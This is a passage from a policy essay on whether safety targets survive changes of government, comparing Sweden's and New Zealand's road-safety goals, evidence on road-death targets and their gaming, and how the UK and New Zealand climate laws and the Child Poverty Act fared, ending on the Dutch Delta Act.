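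Labour retreated from the most visible part of its own strategy before it lost power. Chris Hipkins became prime minister in January 2023, an election year, and in March he cut the programme of lower speed limits back to the most dangerous 1% of state highways, along with places such as the areas around schools. National won the October election and formed a coalition with two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First. New Zealand First had also been in the cabinet that approved Road to Zero.

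A year later, the coalition published its replacement, the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *New Zealand's road safety objectives* (2024). In it, the minister, Simeon Brown, rejected the previous government's "blanket speed limit reductions" and told road authorities to reverse them by July 2025. The principles that now guide decisions include value for money, public acceptability and "the need to get to destinations efficiently". Decisions therefore weigh safety against travel time again, a practice Tingvall had wanted to end. As evidence, the ministry observes that the richest countries with the lowest road death rates, Sweden among them, have urban limits of 50 km/h or more, with exceptions for lower limits. These exceptions matter in Sweden, where the 1997 bill let municipalities impose 30 km/h in built-up areas and VTI estimated that the lower speeds could cut deaths there by 70%.

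The new objectives contain no long-term goal of zero and no target for deaths, but they do set other numbers. The government gave the police NZ$1.335 billion over three years and asked for 3.3 million breath tests a year, 50,000 roadside drug tests and 430,000 speeding tickets written by officers. For the first time, part of the money, NZ$72 million, depends on the police doing this work. New Zealand replaced what the first section calls an outcome target with output targets. Much of the old system survived under other names, and its enforcement probably got stronger.

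Meanwhile fewer people died. New Zealand recorded 371 road deaths in 2022, 342 in 2023, 292 in 2024 and 272 in 2025. A straight line from 2018 to the abandoned target would pass through about 290 in 2025, so deaths are ahead of a schedule that the government no longer follows. Sweden is slightly behind the schedule it has kept. (Sweden's roads remain much safer, with about 2 deaths per 100,000 people in 2024 against about 5.5 in New Zealand.)

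Both sides can claim credit for the fall in road deaths. The ministry credits the police, who carried out over 850,000 more breath tests in 2023/24 than in the year before, and it puts the lives saved at 37 without showing how it got the number. That year began in July 2023, when Labour was still in office. Defenders of Road to Zero can answer that most of the lower limits and all the new barriers were still in place in 2024, the year of the largest drop. The 2025 figures are harder for them to explain, because many limits went back up by July and the total kept falling, though half a year of national figures can't show much about the roads where the limits changed. Newer cars and a weak economy may also have contributed. Sweden's experience in 1993 shows that a fall in traffic can look like a success for policy.

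### What differed

| | Sweden | New Zealand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who adopted the goal | Parliament, with no party against | The cabinet |
| Time until the other side took office | Nine years | Four years |
| Early costs to the public | Few, and some left to municipalities | Lower limits on national highways |
| The opposition's complaint | The government was missing its targets | The government was slowing drivers down |
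| What a successor had to do to drop it | Ask parliament to reverse its decision | Publish a new document |

Results are a poor explanation for the difference. When Sweden's government changed in 2006, the country was about to miss its interim target by some 200 deaths. New Zealand in 2023 was roughly 10% below its starting point with seven years to go, which was slow progress but hardly worse than Sweden's. Consultation doesn't explain much either, since both governments consulted widely and heard mostly support.

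Shared ownership of the goal looks more important. Every Swedish party could call the goal its own. An opposition that shares a goal can usefully attack the government for falling short of it, and remains committed to it after winning power. National had never signed up to Road to Zero, so it could treat the strategy as Labour's. Shared ownership still doesn't guarantee that a goal will last, since New Zealand First helped adopt the strategy and then helped replace it.

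The timing of contested measures probably mattered too. Swedish parties argued about speed, and the Moderates dissented on speed limits in 2004, but by then Vision Zero was seven years old and they could oppose a measure without opposing the goal. In New Zealand, the goal, the action plan, the budget line and the unpopular speed limits were all called Road to Zero and arrived within about three years, so voters angry about the speed limit on the road to Taupō were also angry about the strategy as a whole.

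Comparing two countries cannot show which of these differences explain the outcome, because Sweden had the vote in parliament, the slow costs and the nine quiet years, and New Zealand had none of them. Sweden also had Volvo, which made the first car to earn four stars in the crash tests that the government helped to fund, while New Zealand has no car industry to profit from safety. Sweden's parties may also have voted for the goal and kept it because they already agreed about road safety. In that case, copying the vote without the agreement would achieve little.

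The choice of cases is also a problem. Sweden and New Zealand are famous examples because one goal lasted and the other didn't, and the comparison leaves out countries where a goal faded without anyone noticing. We could learn more from mixed cases, such as a goal that every party voted for but that made driving slower within two years, or a goal that one party imposed but that burdened nobody. If the first kind tends to survive and the second tends to disappear, agreement between parties matters more than the burden a goal places on people.

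## Do safety targets reduce harm?

It is unclear whether safety targets reduce harm, and so whether they are worth protecting. The best evidence comes from road safety, because dozens of countries have set numerical targets and most of them count deaths in a similar way. In the better cross-country estimates, countries with targets have roughly 5 to 10% fewer deaths over several years than similar countries without them. That would be a useful gain, but nobody has shown that the targets cause it. New Zealand's road deaths kept falling after the government dropped its target, while Sweden, which kept its own, had as many deaths a year in 2017–19 as in 2010.

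### Countries with and without targets

In 2006, S. C. Wong and colleagues published *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction*, which covered 14 countries that set targets between 1981 and 1999. They compared the change in each country's road deaths after it set a target with the change in a group of other countries. For example, if deaths fell by 20% in a country with a target and by 10% in its comparison group, the country had 11% fewer deaths than if it had followed the group (0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89). According to WSP, the average reduction across the nine countries in the pooled analysis was 17.4%.

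The comparison is valid only if deaths in the comparison countries had been moving in a similar way beforehand, so the method tests which countries can be included. Allsop, Sze and Wong later corrected an error in that test, which lowered the estimate from 17.4% to 10.4%. They concluded in *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets* (2011) that the main message still held. The effect was in the same direction, but two-fifths of its original size had depended on the wrong choice of comparison countries.

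Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, had already compared 15 countries over a longer period, from 1965 to 1999. Countries with targets did 5.6% better over about seven and a half years, or less than 1% a year, and the difference was statistically significant only when he pooled many countries and years. WSP describes these studies together as "strong evidence", but Elvik called his own study inconclusive because he could not carry out the analyses rigorously enough.

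The main difficulty is selection. A government that sets a road safety target has usually just decided to take road deaths seriously, and it might have built crash barriers and breath-tested drivers anyway. Matching countries on their past trends helps account for those that were already improving, but it can't identify a government that has only recently changed its priorities. Governments may also set targets after an unusually bad year, and the next few years would probably be better whatever they did. In *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable?* (2010), Wong and Sze found better long-run trends in all seven countries they studied, but they accepted that the targets "may not themselves be responsible" and treated them as a sign of commitment.

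WSP's own, more recent comparison found that countries with a target cut road deaths by 23% between 2010 and 2019, against 12% for four countries without one (Britain, Canada, Israel and Switzerland), although the two groups had performed similarly before 2010. WSP treats the four as having had no target in either period, but *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, by Sze, Wong and Lee, lists targets for all four in the years up to 2010. The comparison is therefore between countries that renewed a target and countries that let one lapse, which makes it more relevant to the question of survival. Four countries are too few to support a firm conclusion. British deaths rose by 1%, while Switzerland cut deaths by 43%, nearly as much as Norway (48%), which had a target.

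Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, since every county has the same national laws and much the same economy. In Norway in the 1980s, counties with numerical road safety targets cut their accident rate per kilometre by more than counties that stated their aims only in words, and those with the most ambitious targets cut it most. But the counties chose their own targets, and their spending on road safety also mattered.

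Britain's road safety targets lapsed, and the number of breath tests that police carried out after collisions fell from about 193,000 in 2010 to 44,000 in 2019. The lapse may have contributed, because a minister with a target to meet might have found the fall harder to ignore, but the government was also cutting police budgets and would probably have done so with or without a target. Britain has since brought targets back in a new road safety strategy, which the accident-prevention charity RoSPA welcomed.

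### Meeting a target and saving lives

Sze and colleagues examined 55 road safety targets, of which 46 had ended by 2012. Countries had met only 18 of those 46. They did better on less ambitious targets: they met or were on course for 19 of the 28 that required cuts of less than 4.5% a year, but only 6 of the 27 that required more.

A modest target is not better than an ambitious one just because it was met. Norway set a target of no increase in deaths between the mid-1980s and 1993, and Sze and colleagues count it as a success. Sweden aimed to cut deaths by 56% between 1989 and 2000 but cut them by only 35%, which counts as a failure.

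Cui, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of quantitative safety targets on road fatality reduction*, used about 20 years of data from 34 rich countries and also found that more ambitious targets were less likely to succeed. They warn that too much ambition harms results. But part of the finding comes from how they measured success. One of their two measures divides the targeted number of deaths by the actual number, so a more ambitious target lowers a country's score even if it saves the same number of lives. If two countries both go from 100 deaths to 80, the one that aimed for 90 scores 1.13 and the one that aimed for 50 scores 0.63.

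The EU's ambitious target of halving road deaths between 2019 and 2030 requires an average cut of 6.1% a year, according to *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels. ETSC's figure is higher than the Commission's 4.6%, probably because ETSC compounds the yearly cuts. About 19,500 people died on EU roads in 2025, 15% fewer than in 2019, but the EU needed a 31% fall by then to be on course. Deaths again fell by only 2% in 2025, and would now have to fall by about 10% a year to meet the target.

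All member states share this target, but their results vary widely. Poland has cut deaths by 43% since 2019, Denmark by 32% and Belgium by 31%, while the Dutch death rate is higher than it was a decade ago. Poland started with one of the worse records in Europe, so it may have had easier improvements left to make. The EU is also considering proposals to freeze safety requirements for a new class of small electric cars for ten years and to exempt electric vans from speed limiters, which suggests the target has little influence on its other decisions. The target does give critics a benchmark, since a 15% fall looks less respectable when compared with 31%.

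### Gaming

A target can also make things worse. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government gave hospitals star ratings and managers with poor ratings could lose their jobs. Waiting times fell sharply. For example, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department dropped from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in mid-2004. But some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entering the building. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years.

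Managers could also game the targets by holding back. If next year's target depends on this year's result, a manager who could treat 20% more patients has a reason to stop at 5%.

The house-fire country could run into the Bristol problem without anybody breaking a rule. Suppose the fire authority has to raise the share of homes with a working alarm from 60% to 80%. The country has five million homes, so two million have no alarm. Half of these are modern flats, where alarms would save 10 lives a year, and half are old houses, where they would save 50. Alarms are much quicker to fit in flats, because a caretaker can let one crew into a whole block. The authority therefore fits alarms in the million flats and, to free up crews, halves the wiring inspections that had been saving 30 lives a year in old houses. It meets the target on time, but deaths rise by 5 a year, because the new alarms save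 10 lives and the cancelled inspections would have saved 15.

A separate figure for old houses would have shown this. New Zealand's goal of 430,000 speeding tickets creates a similar temptation, since officers can write tickets fastest on busy roads, which aren't always the roads where speeding causes deaths.

Road deaths are hard to game because the police and hospitals record them, not the road agency. Serious injuries are easier to miscount. Countries have defined them differently and some under-report them, which is why WSP compared only deaths. The temptation to cheat also depends on how much an agency gains by meeting its target. Swedish politicians often respond to a missed goal by giving the agency more money, so it has little reason to cheat but may also have less reason to act quickly.

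### Can zero be a rational goal?

No sizable country has gone a year without a road death since cars became common. Critics of Vision Zero argue that it is irrational to aim for zero road deaths because that will never happen.

In *Vision Zero – Is It Irrational?* (2007), the philosophers Holger Rosencrantz, Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson argue that a goal is rational if setting it helps people to achieve it. It should therefore be precise, possible to evaluate and motivating, and people should be able to get closer to it, even if they can never fully reach it. Political movements have fought for freedom and justice for centuries without expecting to achieve them completely, and a country that halves its road deaths while aiming for zero has still made a worthwhile gain. Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries, is precise about the direction and the end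 point but not about the date. It is also unclear how to judge a year in which deaths fall and serious injuries rise.

Critics argue that hopeless goals make people give up. Experiments by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham partly support this. People generally try harder when a goal is harder, provided they are committed to it and able to reach it, but beyond some point they may become resigned. Robert Long, an Australian critic of safety slogans in mining and construction, argues that a target of zero is always past that point. In interviews with 20 Swedish municipal politicians in the mid-2000s, most called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few thought an impossible vision was meaningless, while others thought it was the only morally acceptable goal. Critics have not shown that Vision Zero makes road safety staff work less hard. Interim targets probably help keep them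 motivated.

Elvik's objection is economic, and I find it harder to dismiss. In 1999 he argued that eliminating one cause of death could be so expensive that a country would have less to spend on the others, and more people would die overall. His calculation relied on the fact that richer people live longer, so that any loss of income leads to more deaths. Defenders of Vision Zero reply that safety rules also create business, and that wealth is only one of many influences on how long people live. These replies weaken his calculation, but a simpler point still holds. If a barrier saves one life and the same money would save three in a hospital, a goal of zero road deaths doesn't help a finance minister choose between them. The defenders' stronger argument is that governments seldom, if ever, ask a workplace regulator to find the economically optimal number of deaths. A country can refuse to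 call any number of deaths acceptable and still use costs to decide which measures come first.

### Zero harm at work

Many construction and mining companies have "zero harm" goals, which often cover every injury, however small. Sweden's road safety goal covers only deaths and serious injuries.

The difference affects what people report. Suppose a building site displays the number of days since its last injury and promises everyone a bonus at 365. On day 350, a loose plank slips and a bricklayer breaks a finger. The bricklayer doesn't want to cost the crew its bonus, and the supervisor doesn't want to explain the accident to head office, so they agree to say it happened at home, which keeps the count going but leaves the plank loose.

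Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty (2017) examined accidents at large British construction firms and found that deaths and life-changing injuries seemed slightly more likely under policies that aim for zero accidents. They called this a "zero paradox" and suggested that such policies shut down discussion of accidents, so firms stop learning. Safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that zero goals encourage companies to manipulate figures and treat injured workers as failures.

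The evidence for this is thin. The difference Sherratt and Dainty found was small, and firms that do the most dangerous work may be the most likely to adopt a zero policy. Accident records also can't show how many injuries workers concealed. On the other side, Gerard Zwetsloot and colleagues (2017) surveyed 27 European companies with a zero-accident vision and found strong commitment among managers and workers. But they had no comparison group, and companies that hide injuries are unlikely to volunteer for a survey. Defenders of Vision Zero add that road officials argue about it constantly and in public. That is a good answer for roads, where the people who count the deaths don't lose a bonus over them, but a weaker one for companies that report on themselves, as AI developers do when one of their models causes an incident.

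### What a target needs

According to the European Commission's *Do targets work?*, a target's success depends on a realistic programme that governments faithfully carry out. Elvik set out conditions for such a programme in *Road safety management by objectives*, a critical study of Norway's system. Norway wanted to halve the number of people killed or seriously injured on its roads before 2020, and it based separate objectives for drivers' behaviour, vehicles and roads on that target. Elvik's conditions include enough money for every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, a reason for each agency to care about its share, and regular feedback on progress. Norway's results fit this account. In *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, Elvik and Nævestad consider it "highly likely" that Norway's version of Vision Zero improved road safety more than would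 otherwise have happened, though they say their statistical models can't prove cause.

Switzerland did nearly as well without a national target. It banned alcohol for new and professional drivers, raised the penalties for serious speeding and rebuilt dangerous sites. A good programme can evidently work without a target. The road safety studies include no clear case of a target working without a programme, so a government that can protect only one should protect the programme.

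It will usually be easier to protect both the target and the programme, because the target lets outsiders notice when the programme is shrinking. For that, the responsible agency has to be able to influence the number with the money it has, and somebody else has to do the counting. The fire authority's alarm figure met both conditions, the second thanks to the autumn inspectors. It still went wrong because an alarm in a modern flat counted as much as one in an old house, so whoever picks the indicator also has to know where people are dying.

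## Does writing a target into law protect it?

New Zealand's transport minister ended Road to Zero by publishing a new document. The same government could not drop the country's climate targets that way, because they were in an Act of Parliament. It had to pass an amending Act to weaken one of them, which it did two years after taking office, and it left the other unchanged.

This suggests a statute gives a target some protection. But almost every member of parliament had voted for the climate law, while National had no part in Road to Zero, so cross-party support may have mattered more than the law. Britain also put long-term targets on climate change and child poverty into statute, and the Conservatives later turned against both.

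### How the UK Climate Change Act works

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires a cabinet minister to ensure that the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. By then the country must remove at least as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits, which is known as net zero.

The Act's interim targets are called carbon budgets. Each one is a legal cap on the country's total emissions over five years, and the government must set it 12 years ahead. If a cold winter raises emissions, ministers can make up for it later in the same period, which an annual cap would not allow.

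The seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, shows the procedure. In February 2025 the Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body that the Act created, recommended a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels. Ministers had to consider this advice and other matters listed in the Act, such as the economy and fuel poverty, but they could have chosen a higher or lower figure. In June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026), accepted the recommendation and laid a draft order before parliament capping emissions at 535 million tonnes, or about 107 million a year. Both Houses then had to approve the order.

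Once a carbon budget is law, the government must publish a plan capable of meeting it. The Climate Change Committee reports on progress every year, and ministers must reply to its recommendations but don't have to follow them. According to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025), the Act leaves the methods to ministers, so the Conservatives are wrong to say that it forces governments to introduce specific policies. They do have a point, because the plan must still meet the cap, and a minister who rejects one measure has to find another.

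### From consensus to a party-line vote

The Act began as a bill that two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted in 2005 and backbenchers from the three main parties introduced. The Labour government resisted it until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the cause to change his party's image. A former aide to David Miliband, then environment secretary, recalled Miliband saying that Labour couldn't be the only major party against the bill. Cameron wanted to go further and let an independent body adjust the targets, but Labour refused to give up that power.

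In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the Climate Change Act and five Conservatives voted against it. Theresa May's Conservative government raised the Act's target from an 80% cut in emissions to 100% in 2019. MPs "nodded through" the change without a vote, according to the BBC's *How the political consensus on climate change has shattered*.

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal the Act. The BBC's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation* quotes the argument that "Labour's laws" had "loaded us with costs" and done nothing to cut global emissions. Reform UK, which is to the right of the Conservatives and was leading the polls, had already promised to drop net zero. Claire Coutinho, the Conservatives' energy spokesperson, had been energy secretary 18 months earlier and had written of the government's "unwavering commitment" to the same targets.

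The seventh budget was the first to reach parliament after this split. The House of Lords approved it on 23 June 2026, but UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that peers first voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement, with no legal effect, regretting energy prices and lost industry. The only Conservative to vote against the statement was Lord Deben, who as the MP John Gummer had helped introduce the campaigners' bill in 2005. The Commons approved the budget the next day by 329 to 93, and TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) gives the vote by party.

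| Party | For the Act, 2008 | For the seventh budget, 2026 | Against the seventh budget, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | 263 | 264 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrats | 52 | 50 | 0 |
| Conservatives | 131 | 0 | 85 |
| Reform UK | (did not exist) | 0 | 6 |
| Others | 19 | 15 | 2 |

Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted almost exactly as they had 18 years before. No Conservative MP voted for the budget.

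Voters have apparently changed their views less than politicians have. The pollster Luke Tryl told the BBC in 2025 that he had found no significant drop in support for net zero and that politicians were more divided than voters. But the argument had shifted to household bills, and Pippa Heylings, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, said that the easy measures were done and the next ones would affect people's lives. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee gave a similar warning in its report on the seventh carbon budget. Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* reports that the MPs said nobody can assume public consent where people feel the costs early and unevenly and the benefits arrive later. The wiring rule also had early, uneven costs and later benefits.

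No government that wanted to repeal the Act has yet had the votes to do it, so the Act's survival doesn't yet show that the law protects the target. The Conservatives still supported the Act when they were in power from 2010 to 2024. Labour now has a large majority, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, reaffirmed the 2050 target at the UN climate summit in November 2026, though he conceded that the old consensus had broken down. The test will come if the Conservatives or Reform win the next election, due by 2029.

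### New Zealand's methane target

New Zealand modelled its Zero Carbon Act on Britain's law. James Shaw of the Greens and Todd Muller of National negotiated it for about a year, and it passed in 2019 with the votes of 119 of the 120 MPs (The Spinoff, *119 of 120 MPs just voted to pass NZ's historic Zero Carbon*). The other MP, David Seymour, then ACT's only one, was absent. The Act set up five-yearly emissions budgets and a Climate Change Commission to "keep successive governments on track" (New Zealand Law Society, *Third reading for Climate Change Response (Zero Carbon) amendment*).

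The Act set two targets for 2050 because about half of the country's emissions come from farming, mostly as methane from cattle and sheep. Long-lived gases such as carbon dioxide had to reach net zero. Biogenic methane, from livestock and waste, had to fall 10% below its 2017 level by 2030 and 24 to 47% below it by 2050.

The coalition that took office in 2023 began by removing or delaying the policies meant to meet the targets. It ended a discount on electric cars, closed a climate fund that had started with NZ$4.5 billion, put off a charge on farm emissions from 2025 to as late as 2030 and lifted a ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration. RNZ's *How Jacinda Ardern's 'groundbreaking' climate law has become 'a shell'* (2025) found that nearly every policy for meeting the targets had gone, most without a replacement, though its list includes a biofuels requirement that ended in February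 2023, when Labour was still in power. National resisted pressure from its coalition partners to repeal the Act itself. Simon Watts, the climate minister, said the government had removed measures that weren't expected to cut emissions directly and was on track to meet its first emissions budget. The Commission agreed about the first budget but thought the next two were unlikely to be met.

By August 2025 the Act had preserved what it spelled out, the targets and the duty to produce budgets and plans. Most of the measures for meeting the targets were ordinary policy, so the coalition could remove them without a vote on the targets themselves. In October the government announced that the 2050 methane target range would become 14 to 24%.

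The scientific case for the change rests on how long methane lasts. Methane breaks down in the air within a decade or so, so if a country emits a steady amount each year, its old gas soon disappears about as fast as it adds new gas, and the warming it causes roughly levels off. Carbon dioxide builds up instead, so its warming keeps growing until net emissions reach zero. The government had asked a panel of scientists how far New Zealand's biogenic methane emissions would have to fall to cause no more warming in 2050 than they did in 2017. The panel answered 14 to 24%, depending on what other countries do. Each extra tonne traps less heat when there is already a lot of methane in the air, so New Zealand needs a smaller cut if the rest of the world keeps emitting. Laura Revell, who served on the panel, says in the Science Media Centre's *NZ's new targets to manage its methane emissions* that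 New Zealand will have to cut more if other countries cut steeply.

The old range had weaknesses too. Luke Harrington, a climate scientist at the University of Waikato, told the Science Media Centre that it came from global scenarios not designed for setting national targets. Dave Frame, another member of the panel, said the 2019 law had made "heroic" assumptions about the world's progress towards limiting warming to 1.5°C. Global methane emissions from farming have risen by 4.1% since 2015. Frame argued that a country that promises far more than others will face a political reaction, and that scaling a target back is much better than losing it.

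The largest methane cut in the new target range is the smallest in the old one. James Renwick, a former member of the Commission, called the decision a "major step backwards". Christina Hood, an independent climate policy expert, estimated that the extra warming would be roughly equivalent to tripling all of the country's other emissions until 2050. Harrington added that if ministers may adjust the methane target to match a temperature outcome, the same reasoning should bring forward the date for net zero carbon dioxide, which ministers did not do.

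Most of this is a disagreement about fairness. The panel could calculate the cut that keeps methane's warming at its 2017 level, but whether New Zealand is entitled to go on causing that much warming is a value judgement, as Harrington said. Ministers had also chosen the panel's question. Under the Act, the Commission already reviewed the 2050 targets, and it had advised a larger methane cut of at least 35 to 47%. The government rejected that advice, arguing that it would make the economy 2.2% smaller in 2050 than it would otherwise be. The law required ministers to hear from the Commission, but it did not stop them from setting up another body with a narrower brief.

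The government introduced the amendment bill on 8 December 2025 and passed it that week under urgency, a procedure that in this case skipped the select committee and public comment. The New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) came into force on 17 December. It also gave ministers two more years to set the emissions budget for 2036–40 and removed the requirement for the country's carbon market to match its pledge under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. It left the net zero target for long-lived gases and the 2030 methane target unchanged.

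Francisco Hernandez, a Green MP, said farmers would now face a change of targets every three years. He warned the coalition, "They will not be able to complain when we use the same process" (Newton, *Bill halving methane reduction targets passes*).

The Act's future now depends partly on the Opportunity Party, which wasn't in parliament when the Act passed. The coalition won 65 of 130 seats in the election of 7 November 2026, one short of a majority. Outlook India's *One Seat Short Of Power* reports that Opportunity, which has seven seats, has made protecting the Commission a condition of its support. ACT wants to abolish the Commission and repeal the Act, according to NEWS WIRE's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. National wants to keep the Commission, although it removed some of the Commission's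 duties to advise and consult. The parties were still negotiating at the end of November.

### The Child Poverty Act

Tony Blair promised in 1999 to end child poverty within 20 years. In March 2010, when Labour was behind in the polls and weeks from losing power, parliament passed the Child Poverty Act, which set four targets for 2020. The best-known target was to have fewer than 10% of children living in households with less than 60% of the median income, when the figure was nearly 20%. Governments had to publish a strategy every three years and take advice from a commission. The Conservatives criticised the emphasis on income but did not try to stop the bill.

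The Act survived five years of coalition between the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. In 2012 the High Court found that ministers had broken the law by writing their first strategy without setting up the commission. In May 2015 the Conservatives won a majority, and by July they had introduced a bill to remove all four targets. It became the Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016, which renamed what was left of the 2010 Act the Life Chances Act and gave ministers a new duty to report on children in workless households and on exam results at 16.

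Iain Duncan Smith, the minister responsible, reasonably complained that a government could meet the main target by giving a few pounds a week to families just below the poverty line, without changing much in their lives. The measure could also improve for bad reasons. Relative child poverty fell after the 2008 recession partly because a fall in median income lowered the poverty line.

But the government could have kept an income target and added others. The same 2016 Act froze most working-age benefits for four years and limited child tax credit to two children per family, with some exceptions. Both measures made the old targets harder to reach, so the government was removing the standard its critics would have used against it.

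The House of Lords defeated the government over the change and won a concession. Ministers must still publish the income figures every year, although they no longer have a target to meet. In 2017 the Scottish Parliament passed its own Act, which set income targets for 2030.

### Why a parliament cannot bind the next one

If a Home Fires Act of 2030 forbade its own repeal before 2060, and a new majority repealed all of it in 2036 with a one-line Act, judges in Britain and New Zealand would follow the later Act. The parliament of 2036 would have the same power to make any law as the parliament of 2030 had, and the earlier parliament couldn't limit that power. The jurist A. V. Dicey gave the classic account of this doctrine, parliamentary sovereignty, in 1885. An English appeal court applied it in 1934, when it rejected a property company's argument that a 1919 Act on compensation overrode a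 later housing Act.

Requiring a larger majority to change a target doesn't protect it if a simple majority can override the requirement. Under Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, a prime minister who wanted an early election normally needed the votes of two-thirds of all MPs. In October 2019 Boris Johnson asked for one and got 299 of the 434 votes he needed. The next day the Commons passed a bill to set an election date, and the bill needed only a simple majority.

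Countries with a written constitution can entrench a target more firmly. Germany's limit on government borrowing is in its constitution, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament. But even a constitutional limit can change quickly when enough parties agree. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament loosened the limit after voters had already elected its successor.

### What a statute still does

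Britain's climate target can't lapse as its road casualty targets did, so the Conservatives have to campaign openly for its repeal. A repeal bill would also need to pass the Lords, who can delay most bills for about a year, though by convention they don't block a government's manifesto promises. New Zealand has no second chamber, and its methane amendment went from introduction to final vote within a week. The repeal procedure probably matters about as much as the need for a vote.

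Writing a target into law also lets people take the government to court over it. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the British government's plan for the sixth carbon budget was unlawful, because ministers had not published enough detail on how they would meet the target. Ministers published a new plan in March 2023, and in May 2024 the court found that one unlawful as well. The Conservative government still supported net zero at the time, so the rulings show that the law could make a government that agreed with the target plan for it properly. The judges could make ministers write a better plan, but they did not order them to cut emissions.

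Parliament can also block legal challenges. New Zealand's parliament voted 67 to 53 to stop people suing large companies for damage from their emissions (ESG Post, *New Zealand passes bill preventing climate litigation against major emitters*). The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, argued that elected politicians, not judges, should decide emissions policy. The law covers companies, not ministers, but a parliamentary majority could limit challenges to the government in the same way.

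The third effect is that legal deadlines can force a public debate. The Climate Change Act required the government to set a seventh carbon budget by 30 June 2026. The sixth, in 2021, had gone through a small committee of MPs without a full Commons debate, according to Smeeton in *Analysis*. By 2026 the parties disagreed, and the deadline led to a debate that put their positions on record. It also gave the Conservatives and Reform an occasion to attack the policy. A majority that dislikes a deadline can move it, as New Zealand's did with the deadline for its 2036–40 budget.

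Investors watch for signs like these, as the landlords in the wiring example would. In November 2025, when New Zealand's government announced that it would cut the Commission's role and separate the carbon market from the Paris pledge, the price of carbon fell by 18% in a day. *Zero Carbon Act overhaul signals end of political consensus on climate change* (McGregor, 2025) quotes a journalist who saw this as a sign that traders had little faith in the government's intentions. The change also allowed ministers to supply the market with more permits, which may explain some of the fall. Either way, the price fell even though the net zero target was still law.

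Unlike the Dutch flood law, neither climate law reserved money for its target. New Zealand's coalition was therefore able to close the climate fund in May 2024 without amending the Act.

### Should one parliament be able to bind another?

The seventh carbon budget starts in 2038, and Britain must hold at least two general elections before then. If the voters of 2038 prefer cheaper energy to lower emissions, it is hard to see why a vote in 2026 should stop them. Thomas Paine called it vanity to want to govern "beyond the grave". Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables in 1789 that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that laws should expire after that long, which would end the Climate Change Act 2008 in 2027.

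One reply is that people sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Katie White, the minister who moved the seventh budget in the Commons, made a version of this argument when she spoke of the temptation to leave hard decisions to "another Parliament, another Government or another generation". The political theorist Jon Elster, who made the Ulysses comparison famous, later came to doubt that it fits constitutions, because in politics the people who impose a constraint are often not the people bound by it.

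A better reply to the objection that binding later governments is undemocratic is that governments already do it when they borrow money, build motorways and sign long contracts, which are rarely considered undemocratic. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued along these lines in 2002 that entrenching a statute is no worse in principle. Emissions are an extreme case, since carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 will still be warming the planet long after the voters of 2038 have died. If today's majority may impose that warming on later ones, it is odd to object when it also tries to impose a limit on emissions.

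The objection is stronger against locking in a number than against locking in a commitment to prevent a harm, because an estimate of how much each country must do is more likely to go out of date. New Zealand's 24 to 47% target rested on assumptions about other countries that turned out to be wrong, and a clause requiring three-quarters of MPs to change it would have protected that mistake along with the target's ambition. The objection mostly doesn't apply to ordinary statutes, because the next majority can repeal them, though it has to hold a vote and give reasons.

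New Zealand tried something stronger in November 2022. During a debate under urgency, the Labour government backed a Green Party proposal to require the votes of 60% of MPs to sell off public water services. Constitutional lawyers objected, including several who did not want the services sold. The country's few entrenched provisions protect the electoral system, and the lawyers argued that if a bare majority could entrench a water policy, the next one could entrench its tax cuts. Labour removed the clause within two weeks.

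## What do a dedicated fund and an independent commissioner add?

New Zealand's coalition could close its climate fund without changing the climate law, and Britain's climate committee can only advise. The Netherlands gave its flood target firmer support by establishing in law a fund for water works and a commissioner who proposes a plan every year. Both have lasted since 2012, but governments have still taken money from the fund, and the work on the dikes is far from finished.

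### From the 1953 flood to the Delta Act

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke the dikes in the southwest of the Netherlands, and the flood killed more than 1,800 people. Over the next four decades the country built the Delta Works, a chain of dams and storm surge barriers. In 2008, after 55 years without a comparable disaster, a committee led by Cees Veerman, a former agriculture minister, considered how to protect the country as the sea rises. It recommended stricter standards, along with a dedicated fund and a commissioner to keep the work going.

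The Christian Democrats and Labour were governing together when the committee reported. By the time the Delta Act came into force on 1 January 2012, Labour was in opposition and the VVD, a right-wing liberal party, led the government. The Act gave the Delta Programme a legal basis. The programme is the joint plan of the national government, provinces, municipalities and regional water authorities for floods, fresh water and building in a changing climate.

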